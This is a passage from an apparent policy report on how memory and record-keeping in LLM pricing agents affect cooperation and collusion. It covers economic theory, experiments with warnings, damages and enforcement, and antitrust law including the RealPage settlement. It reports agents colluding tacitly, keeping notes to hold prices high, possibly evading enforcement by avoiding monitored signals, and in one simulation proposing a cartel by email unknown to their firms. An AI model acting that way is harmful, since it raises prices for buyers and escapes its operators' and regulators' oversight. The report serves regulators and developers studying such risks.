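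Leaving prices out of the log allows cooperation without supporting collusion only if the wholesalers cannot learn about price cuts in another way. Suppose B hears about half of them from the bakeries. If B responds only by cutting its own price, the high price holds only when δ is at least 2/3. But B can also stop delivering flour. A price cut then gains A one point but, half the time, loses it two points in every later period, which lowers the threshold back to 1/2. Breaking both promises at once is no more attractive, because the log always shows the missed delivery.

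| What B learns about A | Minimum δ for deliveries | Minimum δ for the high price |
|---|---|---|
| Every breach | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Half of all breaches | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Every missed delivery, no price cuts | 0.50 | Never holds |
| Every missed delivery, half of price cuts, separate responses | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Every missed delivery, half of price cuts, joint response | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A good delivery record can help two competitors enforce a high price even though the record contains no prices. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston analysed links of this kind between markets in 1990. The risk of collusion is much smaller when the record covers dealings between a buyer and a seller, because the buyer does not want the price to stay high.

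### What to record, and for whom

Shortening the record does not separate cooperation from collusion, since one remembered round can be enough for either. It may even favour collusion. If sellers change prices every hour and deliver once a week, a 24-hour record contains 24 rounds of prices and probably no delivery. A short record may still be useful for other reasons, such as making it easier for language-model agents to forgive.

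A summary could in principle keep records of deliveries and leave out prices, but the agent may still keep a conclusion it drew from those prices. The agent that wrote itself a note to stay between $2.30 and $2.40, for example, could follow it without seeing any price history. Cahyono found that deleting one part of an agent's memory often did not stop the collusion. Developers who remove rivals' prices therefore also need to check the agent's notes.

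Summaries can also be unfair to honest partners. For example, a summary that says "B missed two deliveries" might leave out that A had not paid for them. A transcript would include this, and so would a short structured entry that lists what each side promised, whether the buyer paid and whether the goods arrived. The structured entry lets a reader recognise a justified refusal without revealing either side's prices to other customers.

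Publishing prices helps buyers compare sellers but also helps sellers notice rivals' price cuts. In 1993 the Danish competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms actually charged for ready-mixed concrete. Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard reported in 1997 that average prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year, and found little evidence that higher demand or scarce capacity was responsible. Publishing how often each firm delivered on time would not have carried the same risk.

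Records that follow an agent to new partners give it a reason to treat strangers well. They could also help cartels if competitors can add to them. Rivals might give bad ratings to a seller that undercuts them, and potential cartel members could use the ratings to choose reliable partners. Accepting ratings only from customers who can prove they paid would make this harder, though a rival could still place a small order to qualify.

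These comparisons rest mostly on theory. The experiments described so far tested either useful cooperation or collusion, but none tested how a single memory design affects both.

### Cartels that limit what their members see

Giving competitors less information about each other does not always make them compete more. Members of the isostatic graphite cartel passed around a calculator, and each secretly entered its own sales. They could see only the total, so each firm could work out its own market share but not the others'.

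Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, explain why a cartel might want to limit what its members know. More information makes collusion easier by helping members detect cheating and adjust their prices to demand. But it also helps them decide when and where to cheat.

This last effect can dominate when firms divide a market by region and each stays out of the others' home regions. If a firm knows the demand in its own region and can tell when a rival has entered, it needs no data on other regions to keep to the agreement. That data would only help it choose which regions to enter and what price to charge there.

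One of their examples shows how this works. Each firm can supply its home region at no cost and any other region at a cost of 1 per unit. Where demand is strong, customers buy 4 minus the price, so the home firm charges 2. Where demand is weak, they buy 3 minus the price, and the home firm charges 1.50. Suppose demand hardly ever changes, and a firm invading another's region thinks demand there is equally likely to be strong or weak. The invader can charge just under 1.50 and always win, or just under 2 and win only if demand is strong. Either way, it expects to earn about 1. An invader that knows the demand earns about 2 in a strong region and 0.75 in a weak one, or 1.375 on average.

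Better-informed firms gain more from cheating, so they have to be more patient to resist it. With ten firms, seeing every rival's prices and sales instead of the industry total raises the minimum δ from about 0.82 to 0.85. The increase is modest, but the usual theory predicts a decrease.

Hiding past prices can help a cartel even when demand and costs never change. In another example from Sugaya and Wolitzky, one firm alternates between a high price and a low one, and its rival does not know which is coming next. If the rival could see the last price, it would know when to invade the firm's market. The proof covers only discount factors between 0.148 and 0.149, although they note that a more complicated scheme would widen the range.

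These results apply to particular markets. In related work, the same economists found that full transparency helps collusion most in standard markets with linear demand where firms choose quantities or sell differentiated products. Most of the pricing experiments also used differentiated products, although with a different demand formula, so hiding rivals' prices from the sellers would probably still make collusion harder. But if agents have divided a market between them, software that replaces each rival's sales figures with an industry total could help them the way the graphite cartel's calculator did.

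A real bidding cartel used a similar precaution, described in *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2026). When the cartel feared that one of the members who had agreed to lose might defect, it kept the planned winning bid secret from them. A member who does not know the winning bid cannot be sure of undercutting it.

Pricing software that serves several competitors could help them collude by limiting the information it gives them. *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) models an intermediary that observes demand or costs and tells firms only what will maximise their collusive profit. When the intermediary observes demand, its best policy is to disclose the exact level when demand is weak but not when it is strong, because undercutting is most profitable when demand is strong. A regulator therefore cannot assume that pricing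 software is harmless just because it gives each client little information.

### Warnings, damages and an extra seller

Regulators can also make collusion less attractive without changing the agents' memory. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested three ways of doing this in Fish and colleagues' pricing game, using the same two prompts but a different model, DeepSeek-V3.1.

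The original result was weaker with this model. In 21 runs with the profit prompt, 76% ended above the competitive price but only about 5% above the monopoly price. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was below the competitive price, whereas GPT-4 agents had charged above it with either prompt.

Garra then ran each remedy seven times with each prompt:

- The warning told agents that a regulator was monitoring the market and that sustained high prices might lead to penalties.
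- The damages rule reduced a seller's profit when prices stayed high. The deduction grew with the seller's recent overcharges and with the average market price over the last 25 periods. Agents saw only their reduced profits, not the rule.
- The extra seller chose its price at random each period, from a narrow range around the two-seller competitive price of 1.47.

The index in the table measures prices, unlike the profit gain, and is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. In the last row, the extra seller lowers these benchmarks to about 1.39 and 1.56.

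| | Average price, profit prompt | Index, profit prompt | Index, undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 1.73 | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Damages | 1.51 | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Extra seller | 1.33 | −0.37 | −0.57 |

The warning more than halved the index for the profit prompt, but six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive price, compared with three under the damages rule. The damages rule worked without the agents knowing about it, presumably because their records showed that high prices had become less profitable. A real regulator would find the rule hard to apply, because it requires knowing the competitive price.

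Adding a third seller had the largest effect. The two agents cut their average price by 0.41, but a third seller lowers the competitive price by only about 0.08, so ordinary competition explains only part of the fall. The agents ended up charging less than their own best reply to the market, which suggests that they misjudged it. Garra notes that prices this low are not necessarily a good target for regulators. Adding a seller to a real market would also cost far more than changing a prompt.

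With seven runs per condition and one model, the exact numbers are uncertain. Garra reports that sentences mentioning price wars in the agents' reasoning fell from 1,610 without a remedy to 503 with the warning, but this decline looks doubtful. The first figure appears to cover 42 runs and the second 14, so the number per run barely changed, from about 38 to 36.

The experiment also weakens the case that retaliation kept these prices high. Agents with the undercutting prompt responded about twice as strongly to a rival's last price as agents with the profit prompt, yet charged less. Fish and colleagues found the opposite pattern with GPT-4.

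### Written bans and enforced rules

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written ban with enforcement in a larger experiment. Two agents, acting as firms, chose how much of two goods to produce. They saw the last 30 rounds and their own notes, and could collude by each taking over one good. The researchers tested three models, in same-model and mixed pairs, and ran 90 games under each of three sets of rules.

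In the first set, nothing prohibited collusion. In the second, the prompt banned colluding and dividing the market. In the third, a separate program checked the public results each round for signs of collusion. It could warn a firm, fine it 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, or suspend it from the market. Firms could clear their records by competing again, and every action went into a permanent log.

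| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Games with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made little difference overall, and its effect varied by model. The average score fell from 3.2 to 2.4 for Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.9 to 3.6 for GPT-5 Mini. Enforcement reduced the score for every model and every pair.

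Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the difference with a standard condition for deterrence. If collusion adds Δπ to a firm's profit per round, the firm has no reason to collude when

pS ≥ Δπ,

where p is the chance that the evidence leads to a penalty and S is the expected cost of that penalty. If collusion adds $100 and a quarter of offences lead to a penalty, the penalty must cost at least $400. A written ban with no penalty leaves S at zero.

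The score fell so much partly because of how the researchers measured it. It depends on how far each firm specialises and how far one firm dominates each good, and the enforcement program checked for the same two signs. Agents could therefore have learned to avoid those signs while restricting output in other ways. Total profit fell by only 16%, and some of that fall came from fines rather than lower prices. Under the enforced rules, each agent also received a notice every round about its status and how to improve it, so the comparison does not separate the effect of fines from that of repeated, specific instructions.

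Results differ on how much a prompt can affect collusion. Garra's warning had a sizeable effect, while the ban tested by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had almost none. Keppo and colleagues found that an instruction not to collude pushed GPT-5-mini's prices almost down to cost. Penalties gave more consistent results in these tests, but they also depend on memory, because the regulator needs a record of past conduct to decide when to impose them.

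### Erasing records or keeping them for investigators

Cahyono's experiments suggest that wiping agents' memories can end collusion that is no longer profitable, but that agents can learn to collude again while collusion is still profitable. Wiping memories also destroys the record of kept promises and any evidence of what the agents did.

That evidence could be unusually good. In a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*, Glad, then acting head of criminal enforcement at the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, argued that software gives investigators more evidence than a conspiracy on paper, because every automated bid, query and change of settings leaves a record. He added that more people tend to know about such schemes, including engineers and data scientists who could become whistleblowers.

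Firms can remove old prices from an agent's prompt and notes while keeping a copy for investigators in an archive that the agent cannot read. The archive should hold the exact prompt behind each price, including the notes and any retrieved memories, and identify the version of the model. Investigators could then rerun the agent's real decisions with a lower rival price to test whether it punishes rivals for price cuts. They could not run this test if the archive held only the agent's latest notes.

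An archive creates risks because it holds confidential data that could leak, and competitors who could read it could use it to monitor each other. The RealPage settlement described below deals with this by generally barring the government and its monitor from disclosing what they obtain, except in legal proceedings. It also requires RealPage to preserve all materials related to the case until the government lifts that requirement. A memory system that automatically deletes old entries could easily violate such a requirement.

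### The need for an agreement in American law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Firms that separately decide to match each other's high prices do not break it. Courts require evidence of what Glad calls "a meeting of the minds", so two sellers whose agents independently learned to punish price cuts would probably not be liable under Section 1, however high their prices.

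Most American cases about pricing algorithms concern competitors that use the same software. Lawyers compare this arrangement to a wheel, with the software company as the hub and its clients as the spokes. The software company's contracts with each client are usually lawful. To prove price fixing, a plaintiff also has to show an agreement among the competitors, which lawyers call the rim.

Courts have reached different results on this point. In December 2024 a court in Seattle allowed a case against Yardi, which sells software for setting rents, to proceed on the theory that the alleged conduct was illegal per se. Under that theory, the plaintiffs would not have to prove that the conduct harmed the market. Two other courts dismissed similar cases about hotel prices, mainly because the plaintiffs had not alleged an agreement among the hotels. In 2025 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of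 one of those cases, *Gibson v. Cendyn*.

Glad applied the same analysis to language models. Prosecutors might treat a model as the hub of a conspiracy if two competitors gave it confidential data and followed its price recommendations, each understanding that its data would shape the other's recommendations. The same question would arise if competing firms' agents shared a memory store, and investigators could use the log of who wrote and read each entry to help answer it.

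Glad also said that intent depends on what people knew when they chose to use a system, not on who wrote its code. This would cover a manager who knowingly uses an agent to fix prices. It is less clear how it would apply if an agent proposed a cartel by email, as some did in Andon Labs' simulations, and no one at the firm knew. Glad stressed that he was not announcing a legal theory, so the speech is only a guide to prosecutors' thinking.

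### The limits on RealPage's data

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department sued it in August 2024 over its use of competing landlords' confidential data. In a July 2026 filing about one of those landlords, Willow Bridge, the department argued that landlords had agreed to align their pricing by sharing data and using the software while understanding its likely effect. On this theory, prosecutors don't need to find a message in which landlords settled on a rent.

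The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* against RealPage, filed in November 2025, sets different limits on using confidential data to recommend rents and to train models. RealPage's software may not use confidential data from other owners' properties, whatever its age, to recommend a rent. A narrow exception lets properties with too little data of their own borrow from one outside their metropolitan area for up to two years. RealPage may train its models on such data only if it is at least 12 months old and does not come from a lease still in force. It may use confidential data on rents to train only one model, which predicts whether tenants will renew after receiving an offer.

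Glad's summary of the settlement mentions the 12-month limit but not the stricter rule for recommendations. Both rules matter for AI agents because they roughly correspond to what a model learned in training and what it can look up when it acts. A comparable policy would let developers train an agent on old market data but bar rivals' confidential records from its prompt and searchable memory.

The judgment also regulates how the software behaves. For example, any limit on how much a recommended rent can change in a day must be the same for increases and decreases, and RealPage may not discourage landlords from rejecting a recommendation. A court-appointed monitor can inspect the code and how RealPage trains its models, normally for three years.

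RealPage did not admit wrongdoing, and the terms bind only the company and those acting with it. In a July 2026 filing, the Department of Justice (2026) describes the judgment as entered, which suggests the court has approved it. Renters' class actions against RealPage and many large landlords also ended in settlements worth nearly $360 million, as Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*.

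The judgment still allows RealPage to use public data, including advertised rents. That is the most important gap for the sellers in the pricing experiments. They reached high prices while seeing only their own results and prices that every competitor could see, so banning the exchange of confidential data would not have changed what they stored in memory.

### California, the European Union and the United Kingdom

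California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, covers pricing tools that two or more people use and that rely on competitors' data, including public data. Using such a tool is unlawful only as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or if someone coerces another person into adopting its recommended price or terms. The law also makes it easier to bring cases under California's main antitrust statute, because plaintiffs need only allege facts that make an agreement plausible, without ruling out independent action at the outset. It probably would not cover two sellers that each run their own agent and never communicate.

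European Union law prohibits agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly coordinate without reaching a full agreement. Firms may still adapt independently to what they see competitors doing. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm cannot escape liability by arguing that an algorithm set its prices, because the algorithm remains under the firm's control.

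A 2016 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice shows why an agent's records could matter. The administrator of Eturas, a Lithuanian travel-booking system, had messaged travel agencies to announce a cap on discounts. The court held that agencies that knew about the message could be presumed to have taken part unless they distanced themselves from it, but that sending it did not alone prove they knew. An AI agent's log could show whether the agent had read such a message and how it responded. A court would still have to decide whether the agent's knowledge counted as the firm's.

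The UK's Competition Act 1998 prohibits anti-competitive agreements and concerted practices. In 2016 the Competition and Markets Authority found that two online poster sellers, Trod and GB eye, had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and had used repricing software to carry out the agreement. People had made that agreement, so the case did not test whether the law applies to agents that learn to keep prices high on their own.
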